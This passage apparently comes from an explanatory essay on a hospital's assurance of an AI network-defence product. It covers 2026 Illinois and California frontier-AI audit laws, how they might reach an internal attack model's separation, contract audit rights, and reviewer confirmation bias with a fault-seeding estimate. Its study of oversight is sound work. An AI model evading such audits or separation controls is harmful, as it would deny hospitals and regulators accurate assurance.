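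The hospital could not rely on audit laws passed in 2026 to do this work. The most demanding is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which applies its audit rule to large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

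The Act could apply to GPT-Red indirectly. According to a summary by BillTrack50 (2026), a developer's published safety framework must cover cybersecurity and the risks of using frontier models internally, among other subjects. An internal attack model seems to fall under both. But an auditor checking compliance with the Act need not check every claim in a company's blog posts. Whether anyone examines GPT-Red's separation may depend on how specifically OpenAI describes it in its framework.

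Neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California has since created a voluntary system. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for approving organisations that assess AI risks, but no developer has to hire one. An approved organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive (2026) describes both laws.

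A company that sells a small network-defence policy is very unlikely to count as a large frontier developer, so the hospital has to secure an audit through its contract. The contract could copy California's rule on fees and require the vendor to let a reviewer chosen by the hospital access the build server, the training records and the place where the attacker is stored.

### Whether assurance cases encourage confirmation bias

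Some critics object that assurance cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. They say the vendor's staff start from the conclusion they need and collect documents that support it. A neat table of claims may then persuade a busy reviewer even though nobody seriously tried to disprove them, just as the mismatched inventory would have looked convincing to anyone who didn't compare the hashes. The objection is good, particularly where the vendor writes the case alone and can't sell the product until someone accepts it.

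One reply is that the bias comes from the people and their incentives, and would exist without an assurance case. A vendor that only signs a statement is under the same pressure and gives the hospital less to criticise. Because the assumption that the hospital had installed the inspected package was written down, the reviewer knew exactly what to check. This is a fair reason to write the argument down, but reviewers may still not read it critically.

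A better reply is to change how people prepare and review the case. Before testing each claim, the vendor can state what result would prove it false, then include all failed tests in the case. The hospital can also pay a second reviewer to argue that the claims are wrong. If that reviewer finds no faults after a serious attempt, the hospital learns more than it would from another document supporting the claims.

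The hospital can measure how careful a reviewer is. Suppose someone plants ten faults in a copy of the case, such as an outdated hash or a missing connection, and the reviewer finds eight of them along with four real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found about 80% of the real faults too, which suggests there are five in total and one is still undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it is probably optimistic because people can only plant the kinds of faults they have already thought of.
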